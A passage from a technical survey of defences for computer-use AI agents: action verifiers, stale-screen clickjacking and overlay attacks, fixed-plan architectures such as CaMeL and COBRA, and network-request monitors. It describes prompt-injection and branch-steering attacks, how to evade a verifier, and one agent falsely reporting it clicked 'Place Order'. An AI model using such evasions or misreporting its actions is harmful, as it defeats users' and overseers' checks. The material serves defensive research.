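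Lee and colleagues tested the system on 300 instructions for 18 mobile apps. They had altered half of the instructions so that the agent's actions no longer matched them. Accuracy ranged from 94.3% to 98.33%, depending on whether the system already had a list of relevant facts from similar tasks. The best version wrongly flagged four of the 150 cases where the actions matched the instruction (2.7%) and missed one of the 150 where they didn't (0.7%). With a sample this small, the true miss rate could be as high as about 3.7%.

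A language model that predicted the effects of clicks by itself did much worse. On the more complex tasks, it raised false alarms in 60% of the correct cases. Feedback from VeriSafe Agent increased the number of difficult tasks the agent completed from 10 to 23 out of 25.

These results depend on screen annotations that Lee and colleagues added by hand to imitate what developers would add, because they did not have the commercial apps' source code. They also didn't test an agent under an attacker's control. VeriSafe Agent strictly enforces a rule only when the agent marks its own action as critical. For other actions, it issues a warning but lets the action through if the agent repeats it. A hijacked agent could therefore leave out the mark and click Send twice. The mail program's developer could close this gap by marking the button as critical in the code.

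Some results, such as the reply to a network request, are impossible to predict, so the application reports the new state after the action. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) relies on checks after the action throughout. A separate visual verifier compares new screenshots with what the user wanted to change and what should have stayed the same. The system also labels each action as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. An agent that moves a calendar entry to the wrong day can move it back, but if it sends the password file to an outsider, the verifier can only report the leak.

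### Checks run by the model companies

Companies that offer computer-use models also check individual actions, without needing the application's code. According to Google's developer documentation, the system that reviews a Gemini model's proposed actions can return a safety decision that blocks an action or requires confirmation. Gemini 3 models also return a stated intent with each action, but it has the same weakness as the text channel.

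Google also indicates that an action is allowed by omitting the safety decision. If a fault drops a decision before it reaches the developer's application, the application cannot tell that the action was not approved. Developers can disable some of the safety policies. A June 2026 entry in Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026), a log of changes to Google's documentation, records a warning that an action may still require confirmation after this, and that applications must still handle safety decisions.

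A developer's program has to acknowledge OpenAI's safety warnings before the agent can continue, but it can easily do so without anyone reading them. In *Computer tool has unacknowledged safety check*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer whose agent had triggered a warning about malicious instructions asks how to stop the error or make the agent ignore it. The example program in Steel's *Drive a browser with OpenAI Computer Use* acknowledges every check automatically, though Steel, which provides browsers for agents, advises developers to require human approval in production.

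The companies' systems work with what the developer's application sends them, normally the user's request, the conversation and a screenshot. They can recognise that a click on Send deserves attention, but they can't tell whether the message is going to a colleague or an outsider unless the address appears in that material.

A sample program from OpenAI does not have to interpret arbitrary clicks, because its author decided in advance which inputs can occur and what state the application will be in when they arrive. It lets the agent edit a file in one text editor, brings that editor into focus before every action, and refuses all inputs except the text of one fixed note and the Select All and Save commands. This is practical for a fixed routine, but not for an agent that has to work across unfamiliar applications.

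### Guarantees and error rates

We can measure how often a classifier that examines pictures and stated reasons is wrong, but we can't guarantee that it will catch every wrong click. The same is true of the companies' checks as long as they judge actions from the same kind of evidence. An error rate measured on a benchmark may not apply to an attack. If a check misses 12.6% of wrong clicks and an attacker gets ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 74%. An attacker may do better still by finding a button or phrase that the classifier misjudges and using it repeatedly.

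With Tactile, a press goes to the Send button if the accessibility tree identifies that button correctly and the application carries out the press command properly. This rules out some misplaced clicks, but the agent could still send an unwanted message.

Gong and colleagues offer a proof that CSAgent never performs an unsafe operation. For conditional functions, however, the proof defines an operation as safe if it satisfies its policy. The proof therefore shows that CSAgent enforces its policies, but the user's safety also depends on whether those policies are correct. Gong and colleagues consider completely correct policies impractical, much like bug-free software. CSAgent also relies on a language model to identify the user's purpose, and if the model misidentifies it, CSAgent can apply the wrong rules.

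VeriSafe Agent has a similar division. Once the rules exist, most of the verification is ordinary logic that gives the same answer every time. But translating the user's instruction into rules can still go wrong, so the system as a whole has an error rate.

For some policies, neither system would need a language model. A company that forbids all email to outside addresses can write the rule itself, and the mail program can report the address before it sends anything. The check then guarantees that the rule is followed, provided that the mail program reports the address accurately, sends the message to that address and runs the check for every way of sending mail. An attacker gains nothing by trying again, since the same rule applies to each attempt. A rule that the agent should send only what the user wanted is harder to enforce, because someone or something has to interpret the user's words.

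Even the simpler guarantee makes it harder to meet Anderson's third requirement, that the mechanism be small enough to analyse completely. The rule about outside addresses may take only a few lines, but the check relies on accurate information from the mail program, so much of that program becomes part of the trusted computing base.

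## Changes to the screen between looking and clicking

A check that correctly predicts a click's effect can be out of date by the time the click arrives, because the agent chooses its action from a screenshot and the interface can change while the model works. Security engineers call the interval between checking a state and acting on it a time-of-check to time-of-use gap.

In the standard example, a privileged program checks that a user may open the file at a certain path, then opens that path a moment later. In between, the user replaces the file with a link to one they have no right to read. The check doesn't prevent this because a path is only a name, and what it refers to can change. The program can avoid the problem by opening the file first and then checking the open file, which remains the same file even if the path later refers to another. Screen coordinates also refer to whatever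 is at that position, but an agent that clicks on coordinates has no equivalent of an open file.

### How long the gap lasts

Suppose an agent has to confirm the "Send to Anna Berg?" dialog:

1. At 0 seconds, the harness takes a screenshot that shows Send at (640, 420), and the model starts to process it.
2. At 3 seconds, a meeting reminder opens over the dialog, with a Join button at (640, 420).
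3. At 6 seconds, the model, which has only the old screenshot, replies with `click(640, 420)`.
4. The harness delivers the click, and the agent joins a meeting.

In the earlier notation, the model and any monitor that examined the same screenshot were judging E(s<sub>check</sub>, a), but the click produced E(s<sub>use</sub>, a).

*Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) measured the gap between looking and clicking for an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6. Over ten OSWorld tasks, the gap averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. Xu cites a similar range, 4.18 to 15.43 seconds, for agents on Android phones. For browser agents, *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives 5 to 15 seconds as the typical time for one step of reasoning.

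Faster models will shorten these times, but other delays add to them. When a harness carries out several actions from one reply, the last action relies on an even older screenshot. A confirmation prompt adds however long the user takes to answer it.

### Web pages that change while the agent thinks

The screen can also change without an attack. The Forbes homepage displays its articles before loading an advertisement that partly covers them, so an agent trying to open an article can click the advertisement instead. Amazon and eBay rotate the promotions on their homepages every few seconds. A person usually notices such a change and waits, but an agent doesn't receive a new screenshot until after it has clicked.

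Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents, including sample programs from Anthropic and OpenAI, on nine pages they had built and five real websites. They looked at three kinds of change:

- The layout changes. For example, a subscription pop-up appears where the link to an article used to be.
- The data changes while the button stays the same. In one test, the user allows the agent to buy a plane ticket for up to $600, and the price rises from $500 to $700 before it clicks.
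- Something expires, such as a one-time password that the agent submits too late.

All ten agents failed every test of changing data and expiring state. Seven also failed every layout test. The other three (Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use) passed the layout tests because they act on an element in the page's structure rather than at a screen position. If the element moves, the click follows it, and if it disappears, the click normally fails. An agent called Midscene also reads the page's structure, but it clicks on coordinates and failed all the layout tests.

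The failures vary in seriousness. Buying a ticket for $700 breaks the user's rule, while an expired password only stops the agent from logging in. In another test, the agent has to report Apple's share price from Yahoo Finance and fails if the price has changed by the time it answers. Any live price is slightly out of date by the time someone reports it, so failing this test is weak evidence of a security problem.

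The threat in this study is a hostile website that times its changes to fall within the gap. The site can misuse a click on its own button without good timing, because its own code determines what the button does. Good timing helps it redirect a click to something that belongs to someone else, such as an embedded payment button, or get around a condition that the agent checked earlier, such as the $600 limit.

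### Deliberate changes on the desktop

Xu assumed a different attacker, a malicious program running in the user's desktop session with ordinary privileges. It can open windows and alter web pages, but it cannot change the agent's code or its messages to the model. One second after each screenshot, the program made one of three changes:

- It opened a new window, which in one version covered the whole screen.
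- It raised a hidden window over the "Place Order" button on a checkout page. The window offered to transfer $9,999 to the attacker.
- It activated a transparent layer across the whole checkout page. The layer caught any click and sent the order form to the attacker's address, and the page looked exactly the same as before.

Xu ran 45 trials of each attack below on each model, 15 on each of three tasks. The table gives the share of trials in which the attack succeeded.

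| Change | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o | Qwen3.6-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-screen window | 66.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Hidden window raised over the button | 100% | 57.8% | 0% |
| Transparent layer in the page | 100% | 91.1% | 100% |

Xu had placed the window where Claude tends to click, and Qwen3.6-plus's clicks landed 5 to 20 pixels below it, so Qwen's 0% does not mean that it resisted the attack. An attacker who had studied Qwen could have moved the window. Smaller windows, such as a banner in the corner of the screen, never redirected a click from Claude. After clicking on the raised window, Claude consistently reported that it had clicked "Place Order".

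These success rates overstate how much the agent adds to the danger. The tests ran on X11, a window system for Linux that normally lets any program in the session read the screen and generate clicks. A malicious program with that access could often place the order without the agent. Jiang and colleagues' hostile website is a weaker attacker, but an agent is much more likely to encounter a hostile website than such a program.

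### Looking again before the click

Warning the model does not help. Jiang and colleagues added a reminder about page changes to one agent's instructions and found no measurable improvement, since the model still had only the old screenshot. The harness has to look again after the model has answered. Xu's defence does this in five steps:

1. The harness takes a fresh screenshot just before it would deliver the click.
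2. It cuts a square of 160 by 160 pixels around the click from both the old and the new screenshot and computes their structural similarity, a measure that equals 1 for identical images. It cancels the click if the result is below 0.92.
3. It compares the rest of the screen and cancels the click if more than 0.2% of the pixels have changed noticeably.
4. It compares the lists of open windows and cancels the click if a new window has a title containing a word such as "security" or "warning".
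5. If all three comparisons succeed, it delivers the click.

The whole check takes less than 0.1 seconds. A second call to a language model would take about 5 seconds, during which the screen could change again.

In the trials with Claude, the check stopped every click after a new window had opened or a hidden window had come to the front. Some comparisons caught changes that others missed. The corner banner left the area around the click unchanged but altered 1.1% of the screen. The comparison of window lists missed the raised window because it was already open when the harness took the first screenshot, but the comparison of pixels around the click detected it. The title rule is the weakest of the three because an attacker can choose a different title.

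Xu saw no false alarms in 30 trials without an attack, but that result is compatible with a true rate of almost 10%. Even a 1% rate would interrupt about one in six tasks if the agent took 18.8 actions per task, as Qwen's did. On a full HD screen, 0.2% is about 4,100 pixels, or a 64-by-64 square, which a rotating advertisement easily exceeds.

Against the transparent layer, the defence stopped only one of 45 clicks, and it stopped that one only because an unrelated animation happened to change enough pixels.

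Jiang and colleagues monitor the page's structure instead. While the model generates its next action, the browser records changes to elements, text, selected attributes and the size of visible elements. If it has recorded any changes when the agent is about to act, the harness cancels the action and alerts the user. They added the monitor to OpenAI's sample agent and ran each of their 14 cases ten times. The agent acted on an outdated page in all 14 cases without the monitor and in none with it. The monitor added less than 0.05 seconds per step.

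This success came partly from a very strict rule. Prices on Yahoo Finance change every few seconds while the market is open, so a model that needs 10 seconds to answer would rarely get to click there. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless updates can cause unnecessary pauses. They measured how often the agent acted on an outdated page but not how many tasks it could still complete.

Structural monitoring might detect Xu's transparent layer, which is an element of the page even though it has no visible pixels. But neither defence would detect a script that replaced only the code behind a button.

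### The remaining fraction of a second

The harness checks the page and then sends the click as a separate command. Jiang and colleagues measured a gap of about 0.13 seconds between the two, during which the page can change. Their browser monitor also receives reports of changes after a slight delay, so it can miss a change that happened just before the check.

They estimated the risk with a simple model. Suppose that the time from the screenshot to the final check is equally likely to take any value between a and b seconds, and that the click follows w seconds after the check. An attacker who changes the page at a fixed time succeeds if the change falls between the check and the click. If w is smaller than b − a, the best possible chance is

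w / (b − a).

With planning times of 10 to 15 seconds and a remaining gap of 0.13 seconds, the attack's predicted success rate is 0.13 / 5, or 2.6%. In practice it succeeded less often, in 2 of 1,000 trials when the page changed after exactly 13 seconds and in 3 of 1,000 when the time was random. This is much safer than leaving a gap of several seconds, but a site that received 10,000 visits from agents could still expect 20 or 30 successes.

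The calculation assumes that the attacker has to guess when the check takes place, but a web page may be able to tell from the pointer. Many automation tools move the pointer to the target before they press the button, and a page can react as soon as the pointer arrives. By then the harness has already finished its check. Attackers developed this trick years ago to use against people.

### Clickjacking defences

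In a clickjacking attack, a hostile web page tricks a person into clicking a button that belongs to another site. The page might place an invisible Facebook Like button over one that offers a free iPad. Huang, Moshchuk and colleagues (2012), in *Clickjacking*, tested several such attacks on volunteers, with success rates from 43% to 98%. In one attack, the page asked for a double-click and opened a Google permission window under the pointer after the first click. Of 90 participants, 43 clicked "Allow" with the second click. Huang and colleagues compared this to a race between check and use in which the person acts on old information.

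Their defence, InContext, puts the check in the browser, which also delivers the click. A site marks a button or form as sensitive. When someone clicks it, the browser takes a screenshot of that area and separately draws the element as it should look on its own. If the two pictures differ, the browser cancels the click. The check took at most 31 milliseconds on the five real buttons and forms they tested.

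InContext also requires the sensitive element to have been visible and still for a minimum time. With a minimum of half a second, one of 89 people fell for the double-click attack. Another version ignored clicks until the user had moved the pointer off the new window and back on, and none of the 88 people who used it fell for the attack. An agent's harness could make that movement automatically, so the movement would not show that the model had seen the new window.

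The minimum time also suits people better than agents, because a person needs only a few hundred milliseconds to react to a change, while an agent can't react until it takes a new screenshot. Xu's windows appeared one second after the screenshot. With an average gap of 6.51 seconds between screenshot and click, they would have been on the screen for about 5.5 seconds before the click, easily long enough to pass a half-second rule. An agent needs a rule that the target has not changed since the screenshot, however long ago that was.

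The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, tried to turn these ideas into a standard. *Clickjacking Revisited*, by Akhawe, He and colleagues, reports that an early draft required the browser to compare two screenshots, much like InContext. The researchers also tricked people into clicking on a Like button that had been fully visible for at least a second, mainly by directing their attention elsewhere, with success rates from 20% to 99%. *User Interface Security and the Visibility API* (Kaminsky, Huang and Maone, 2016) dropped the screenshots because reading pixels back from the graphics processor was likely to be too slow. Instead, it has the browser draw protected content on top of everything else and lets a site specify how long that content must have stayed unchanged before a click counts. The default is 0.8 seconds. The maximum is 10 seconds, which is shorter than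 the longest gap in Xu's measurements. This working draft is the latest version the W3C has published.

Clickjacking also works on agents. Jones, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft placed a hidden payment form under an "Enter the blog" button, and OpenAI's Operator clicked it when they asked for a summary of the latest post. In *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (2025), they attribute the failure partly to the gap between the agent's observation and its click. But a form hidden there from the start would deceive the agent even without a gap, and a second screenshot would look the same as the first. InContext could have stopped the click if the payment site had marked its form as sensitive. OpenAI has since introduced mitigations.

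### Delivering a click only if nothing has changed

Programs that share memory face a similar race, and processors offer an instruction for it called compare-and-swap. A program supplies the value it expects to find in memory and the value it wants to write. The processor writes the new value only if memory still holds the expected one, and nothing else can change the memory between the comparison and the write. If the comparison fails, the program reads the memory again and retries.

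A browser could deliver clicks in the same way:

1. Along with each screenshot, the browser gives the harness an identifier and a version number for every element the agent might use.
2. The browser increases an element's version number whenever something that affects its meaning changes, such as its label, its position or the code behind it.
3. The harness sends the click together with its expectation, for example "element 57, version 12".
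4. The browser finds the element that would now receive the click. It delivers the click only if the identifier and the version both match, and it runs no code from the page between the comparison and the delivery. Otherwise it returns an error, and the agent takes a new screenshot.

Comparing version numbers is safer than comparing appearances because an element that changes and then changes back will look the same but have a new version number.

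Jiang and colleagues propose something similar, a click that takes effect only if a precondition holds, such as a match on the target's identity, position or a digest of its attributes. They note that web browsers currently offer external agents no way to check a page and act on it in one indivisible step.

It is not obvious what a version should cover. A version that covers only the Buy button stays the same when the price next to it changes, while one that covers the whole page causes a refusal whenever a new advertisement appears. The application's developer is in the best position to decide what each button depends on, such as the price for the Buy button and the recipient's address for the Send button.

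The harness cannot provide this guarantee by itself, because it runs separately from the software that receives the click. A window system could withhold a click unless the expected window was still on top, which would stop Xu's raised window but not the transparent layer inside the page. A browser can distinguish the elements of a page, but only the application can reliably connect an element to the data it will use.

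Before clicking, Playwright, a widely used tool for automating browsers, checks that the element has kept the same position and size for two consecutive animation frames and that no other element would receive the click. It does not compare the page with what the agent saw several seconds earlier.

The agent code in Chromium (2025), the open-source project behind Google Chrome, comes closer. Chromium keeps the page content from the agent's last observation. Just before an action, the browser compares the target with that record. If the comparison fails, the browser logs "TOCTOU Check Failed" and does not perform the action. According to a comment in the code, the check is synchronous so that the browser's state cannot change between the check and the action. Web pages run in separate processes from the browser, and the page's process also compares the target with the last observation.

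This binds a click to an element but not to a version of it. The record that the browser passes to the page's process contains the element's identifier, position and size, but not its text, so comparing the element with that record can't detect that a price has risen from $500 to $700 or that a button's label has changed from "Save" to "Send". For clicks on coordinates, the browser also checks that the point still belongs to the same frame (embedded document). It skips this check if there is no earlier observation, and according to a code comment, the developers still have to decide what to do in that case.

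### Freezing the interface

Another way to close the gap is to stop the interface from changing while the agent thinks. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could briefly freeze part of a page, so that scripts cannot move or cover anything there until the click has arrived. A harness that runs the agent in a virtual machine could suspend the whole machine after each screenshot. Xu objects that freezing the operating system would break programs that depend on continuous updates. The click also has to arrive before anything else changes the screen when the machine resumes.

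Even a perfect freeze applies only to the user's computer. Suppose the agent sees a ticket for $500, the browser freezes the page, and the airline then raises the price to $700. The page still shows $500, so the browser finds no change and delivers the click, and the airline's server may charge $700. Here the freeze makes matters worse, because it stops the page from showing the new price. One-time passwords also keep expiring on the server while the page is frozen.

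The same can happen with "Send to Anna Berg?" if the mail program looks up her address on a company server. A colleague could edit the entry after the agent takes its screenshot, and every element on the frozen screen would still match. To prevent this, the click has to trigger a request that includes the expected address or price, and the server has to compare it with the current one as it carries out the request.

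## Fixing the plan before the agent sees the screen

Prompt injection works because the model that chooses the next action has just read the attacker's text. A developer can avoid this by having a model choose all the actions before it reads anything an attacker could have written.

Fixing the plan in advance takes two models. A planner receives the user's request and writes a program. While the program runs, a perception model reads the web pages, emails or screenshots and returns values such as a date or an address, but it cannot add a step to the program. The programmer Simon Willison proposed this split in 2023, and Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues developed it into a full system called CaMeL in 2025. In CaMeL, an interpreter runs the planner's program and records where each value came from. Before the program calls a function such as `send_email(to, subject, body)`, the interpreter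 can check a policy, for instance that the recipient is allowed to read the attached document.

The split rules out some requests entirely. A planner cannot write a program for "read my email and do whatever my boss asks", because the steps are in text it is not allowed to see.

### One plan for many possible screens

Planning is much harder for an agent that uses a screen, because the planner has no information about which window is open, where the buttons are or whether a cookie notice covers the page. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) argue in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* that the possibilities at each step are predictable enough to plan for. Their planner writes one complete program with branches for the situations it predicts, and never revises it.

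The program follows a pattern called observe-verify-act. It first has the perception model describe the screen. It then calls `verify_hypothesis`, which uses a language model to compare that description with a condition the planner wrote in advance, and returns OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN. To act, it calls `find` to get a control's coordinates and clicks there.

Suppose a user has a shop's page open and wants desk lamp 4417 in the basket if it costs at most $50. A simplified plan could look like this:

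```
page = summarize_screenshot_content("Describe the page and any pop-up.")

if verify_hypothesis(page, "A cookie notice covers the page.") is OK:
    click(find("the button that accepts cookies"))
    page = summarize_screenshot_content("Describe the product and its price.")

if verify_hypothesis(page, "This is lamp 4417 and it costs at most $50.") is OK:
    click(find("the Add to basket button for lamp 4417"))
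else:
    stop("The lamp is missing or too expensive.")
```

The planner has never seen this shop, but it includes the cookie branch because many websites show a cookie notice. Real plans are much longer because they try several descriptions of each button, check whether the screen changed after a click, and search or scroll if they find nothing.

Foerster and colleagues compared their plans with CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo, a benchmark where agents call typed functions instead of using a screen. The table gives averages per plan.

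| Setting | Lines of code | Tool calls | Branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed functions (AgentDojo) | 51.8 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| Screen, without observe-verify-act | 71.6 | 19.8 | 11.3 |
| Screen, with observe-verify-act | 213.3 | 41.1 | 39.7 |

Roughly half the steps in a screen plan are fallbacks that do not run. About 24 of the 40 branches depend on the perception model's output.

### How many tasks the plans complete

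The older model Claude Sonnet 4.5, working alone with at most 15 steps, solved 109 of the 339 OSWorld tasks that a script can check. Foerster and colleagues then used it as the perception model, with GPT-5 as the planner, on those 109 tasks. Together the two models solved 31 of them (28%) with one attempt per task and 62 (57%) with five.

The 57% is a pass@5 figure, which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. It is an upper bound on practical performance, because someone or something would have to recognise the successful attempt. Repeated attempts can also have consequences outside a benchmark, where five attempts at ordering a lamp could produce five orders.

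The paper also reports an improvement of up to 19% for small open models. UI-TARS, a model with 7 billion parameters, scored 24.4% on all 369 tasks by itself with one attempt per task, and 29.0% with the planner and up to three attempts. But with one attempt per task in both cases, it solved 60 of the 339 checkable tasks alone and 51 with the planner.

Most of the difficulty is in planning. Changing the perception model barely affected the results, and success rates after five attempts stayed between 65.0% and 68.3% on the same 60 tasks. Changing the planner had a much larger effect. On a set of 17 tasks, GPT-5's plans solved 12 and the weakest planners' plans solved four, so better planners may well recover some of the lost performance.

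### What the plan guarantees

Fixing the plan in advance guarantees control-flow integrity, which means that the planner wrote every function call that runs, and each call runs in the order and under the conditions that the program specifies. If a product review contains an instruction to open the user's email, the lamp plan has no call that does this, and neither the review nor the perception model can add one.

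The guarantee does not cover the values the program uses while it runs, such as the coordinates from `find`, the answers from `verify_hypothesis` and any text copied from the screen. When the plan includes a click, the perception model determines where it lands.

*Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the problem on a copy of a web forum. The user wanted to upvote a post, and the program called `find` to locate the upvote button. Misleading text elsewhere on the page caused the perception model to return the position of the downvote button on a different post. The program clicked there in four of five runs. It followed the same branch and executed the same line as without the attack, so control-flow integrity held throughout.

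Foerster and colleagues expect serious harm to be harder to cause than a wrong click. To redirect a bank transfer, for example, an attacker would need a plan that already includes a transfer, and would have to deceive the perception model about at least two things, such as the recipient field and the confirmation button. That is reasonable for a form with several steps, but on a site with a one-click purchase button, one misdirected click could be enough.

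### Branch steering

An attacker can also influence the conditions. In branch steering, false information on the screen makes the program take a branch the attacker prefers, even though the planner wrote that branch for a legitimate purpose. An advertisement that looks like a cookie notice could trigger the lamp plan's cookie branch, where the next click opens the advertiser's site.

Foerster and colleagues tested two defences that check the perception model's answers against additional evidence:

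- *DOM consistency* uses another model to compare the answer with the structure of the page.
- *Multi-modal consensus* adds a model from a different company, which examines the screenshot and the answer. An image designed to fool one model often fails to fool another.

The DOM check flagged 6 of 10 attacks that used an ordinary image advertisement. It is weaker against advertisements that include their own HTML, because the attacker then writes part of the evidence. The consensus check flagged 5 of 10 attacks of that kind. In 17 harmless tasks with up to five attempts each, the DOM check raised false alarms in four tasks and the consensus check in three. Specially altered pixels in an advertisement got past even the consensus check. The consensus check also raised token use to about 6.6 times that of an undefended agent, compared with 1.9 times for the planner alone.

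Foerster and colleagues conclude that any defence of the data in such a plan will be probabilistic, because CaMeL's policies work on functions with a known meaning and the meaning of `click` depends on the screen. Their argument is convincing for a check on the click or on the perception model's answer, but it does not apply to a later check on the request to the server, which may contain an address or an amount.

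### Limits for each branch

Several of the same researchers took that route nine months later. Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, present COBRA, which keeps the fixed plan and limits what each branch may do:

1. The planner writes the program from the user's request and from descriptions of websites and tools that the user has approved.
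2. Ordinary code extracts the program's branches. The planner then lists the permitted destinations, tools and field values for each one, still without any information from the screen.
3. The interpreter runs the program and activates the limits of the current branch. Limits from outer branches continue to apply inside inner ones, and permissions end when the program leaves the branch.
4. Two proxies compare outgoing traffic with the active limits. One handles web requests and the other handles calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of offering tools to agents.

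In the lamp plan, the final branch might permit only a request to the shop's basket with item number 4417. If a misdirected click added another product, the request would have a different number and the proxy would block it, so COBRA does not have to determine what was under the pointer.

Zingrillo and colleagues built a benchmark of 101 tasks for this kind of attack. None of the 199 attack runs succeeded against COBRA. When the researchers switched off the protection that each group of attacks targeted, 87.4% succeeded. On the 74 configurations that all the agents could run, attacks succeeded 90.5% of the time against an ordinary agent and 87.8% of the time against Foerster and colleagues' system. COBRA kept 97% of that system's performance on harmless tasks.

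The fixed plan alone therefore made almost no difference on this benchmark, where most of the attacks are ones a fixed plan permits. But attacks designed to introduce actions outside the plan also succeeded 89% of the time against the earlier system. A likely explanation is that clicks within the plan had effects the planner did not intend.

COBRA also blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks from four benchmarks by other researchers. The 23 it did not block are informative:

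- In 13 cases, a malicious tool server received exactly the call the user wanted and secretly did something else.
- Two attacks changed only the meaning of free text in a permitted request.
- Eight exploited flaws outside COBRA's scope, such as bugs in the client or server software.

The result also depends on how much information COBRA has about each website. By default, it restricts only which sites the agent may contact. In a test on copies of GitLab and Reddit, this stopped the five attacks that sent data to another site but none of the 14 that misused the site the agent was already using. With approved agent sitemaps, which list a site's operations, COBRA stopped all 19.

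A language model writes COBRA's limits and can get them wrong. Zingrillo and colleagues wrote down the correct limits for 30 cases in advance, and COBRA's limits matched in 28. Of the other two, one blocked a legitimate operation and one allowed an unauthorised one. If a request lacks an important value, such as a delivery address, COBRA should ask the user before it fixes the plan, and it did so in 20 of 22 cases. But when users replied that the agent should use the address already on file, COBRA completed none of 11 tasks, though it stopped safely each time.

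COBRA also can't check a value that never appears in the request. Adding the lamp to the basket may send only its item number, and then the $50 limit still depends on the perception model reading the price correctly. The proxies don't cover an email program that sends through SMTP (the standard protocol for outgoing mail) or a desktop program that writes directly to the file system. They don't count permitted requests either, so a program that repeats a step after a lost confirmation could place the same order twice.

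Planning without seeing the screen still reduces performance. On 361 desktop tasks with five attempts each, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 184 by itself and 140 when it served as both planner and perception model in COBRA. With GPT-5 as planner and the much weaker UI-TARS as perception model, COBRA completed 133, compared with 85 for UI-TARS alone.

### Committing to one action at a time

Secure-CUA, the system that Choudhary and colleagues propose, lets the planner see part of the screen. Their example is a shop owner who asks an agent to copy a customer review into a product's Description field. The review might contain an instruction to paste it into the Title field instead. The system handles each action as follows:

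1. Trusted software covers every region that could contain text or images from outsiders with a numbered placeholder.
2. The planner receives the masked screen and writes a short program for the next action. The program fixes which questions to ask about the hidden regions and how it may use the answers.
3. An isolated model reads the requested region and answers. Free text, such as the review, stays sealed, so the program can pass it on but the planner cannot read it.
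4. Another model locates the Description field on the masked screen. It never receives the review either.
5. The trusted software checks that the element at those coordinates is an editable text field and that the screen has not visibly changed. It then inserts the review.

The planner chooses the Description field before any model reads the review, and the instruction in the review becomes part of the text in that field. Masking also protects the step that the upvote attack exploited, because the model that finds the button no longer sees the misleading text.

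Since the planner can look again after every action, it doesn't have to predict the whole task. Choudhary and colleagues compared three agents on 400 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark with copies of a shop, a shop's administration site, a forum and GitLab. Over five runs with each of three current models, Secure-CUA completed 53.55% of the tasks and an undefended agent completed 55.12%. Foerster and colleagues' system, with a single plan and no second attempt, completed 13.17%, about a quarter of the undefended agent's rate. With one attempt on OSWorld, their system retained a similar share, 28%. Secure-CUA took about three times as long as the undefended agent.

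These runs did not include attacks, so the case for Secure-CUA's security is a proof that outsiders' content can influence an action only in ways the short program permits. The proof assumes that the masks cover everything an attacker controls, that the model finds the right control on the masked screen, and that the application's own buttons do what they should. Choudhary and colleagues wrote the masking rules by hand, from 18 entries for the forum to 123 for the shop's administration site. An omitted rule would expose the planner to an attacker's text.

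A false answer can also cause harm without breaking the guarantee. If the program uses the isolated model to check whether the lamp costs at most $50, a misleading product description can lead the model to wrongly return "yes", and the program will then continue as written.

### Functions in place of clicks

Another way to protect the target is to remove clicks from the plan. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the planner a set of functions for each website, such as one that adds a given product to the basket. Trusted code carries out each function, so no model has to find a button while the program runs.

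In one study, researchers classified 860 WebArena tasks by hand and judged that a fixed program could complete all of them, 81% without any language model at run time. This result assumes that every site offers a complete set of functions for the program to call, which rarely exists. For example, the WebArena forum's own programming interface supports only 33% of the forum's tasks.

In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built the missing functions by hand for four WebArena sites. Some of these functions operate the site's normal pages through scripted browser actions. Their agent, Baya, completed 77.8% of 581 tasks, compared with 55.1% for an agent that used only the browser and 66.7% for one that chose between the same functions and the browser as it went along. In a prompt-injection test on two of the sites, no attack succeeded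 against Baya, while 25.5% succeeded against the browser-only agent.

If a Baya program fails, the planner may write a new one, but it receives only error messages from the trusted functions and no content from the website. Chow and colleagues exclude attacks that change the outcome of a permitted step, such as when a seller tricks the agent into choosing a counterfeit. The functions also have to be updated as each website changes.

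### Whether a fixed plan is complete mediation

With a fixed plan, the interpreter runs only the planned calls, so an attacker cannot insert a new click. But like a harness that intercepts every input, the plan falls short of complete mediation, because a planned click can still cause an access that nobody checked. Choudhary and colleagues list complete mediation by the trusted software among the assumptions of their proof, but they mean only that every command from the agent passes through that software, which need not check each file or payment the command affects.

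Function calls come closer because they identify the operation and its arguments. But the plan is still a list of steps that a model predicted would be useful, and it can conflict with a policy. If a company forbids email to outside addresses and an employee asks the agent to send one, the planner can write a valid program that breaks the rule, so a separate check has to enforce it.

Fixing the plan in advance also only partly meets Anderson's requirement of a small, analysable mechanism. Engineers can examine the interpreter and the proxy, which are ordinary programs, but the planner is a large language model. In COBRA it writes both the plan and the limits, so its mistakes can allow actions that should be blocked. Trusting the planner is safer than trusting a model that reads hostile web pages, because an attacker has few ways to reach it, but no one can analyse it completely.

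A fixed plan does help determine whether the user or a web page prompted a message, which a mail server cannot determine alone. Every step comes from a program written before the agent read anything, so a hostile page cannot add one. If the user asked for a plain message to Anna Berg, no email can add a step that attaches the password file.

If the user asked for the weekly report as an attachment, however, the plan includes attaching a file, and a deceived perception model could select the password file instead. The address would be correct and the program would run as written. To stop the message, a checkpoint would need a record of which file the user meant and a way to identify the file in the outgoing request.

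## Checking the network request instead of the click

When an agent changes something on a website, the browser normally has to send a request to the site's server. Unlike a click, the request often identifies the operation and the item it applies to. A monitor could therefore let the agent click freely and check each request before it leaves the browser. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents such a monitor, a Chrome extension called ceLLMate. It works with any agent that operates the browser, and COBRA's web proxy is a modified version of it.

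### Another route to a blocked site

Meng and colleagues start from a real attack on OpenAI's Operator. A user asks the agent to investigate an issue, or bug report, on GitHub. An attacker wrote the issue and included instructions to open Hacker News, where the user is logged in, copy the user's private email address and send it to the attacker's site.

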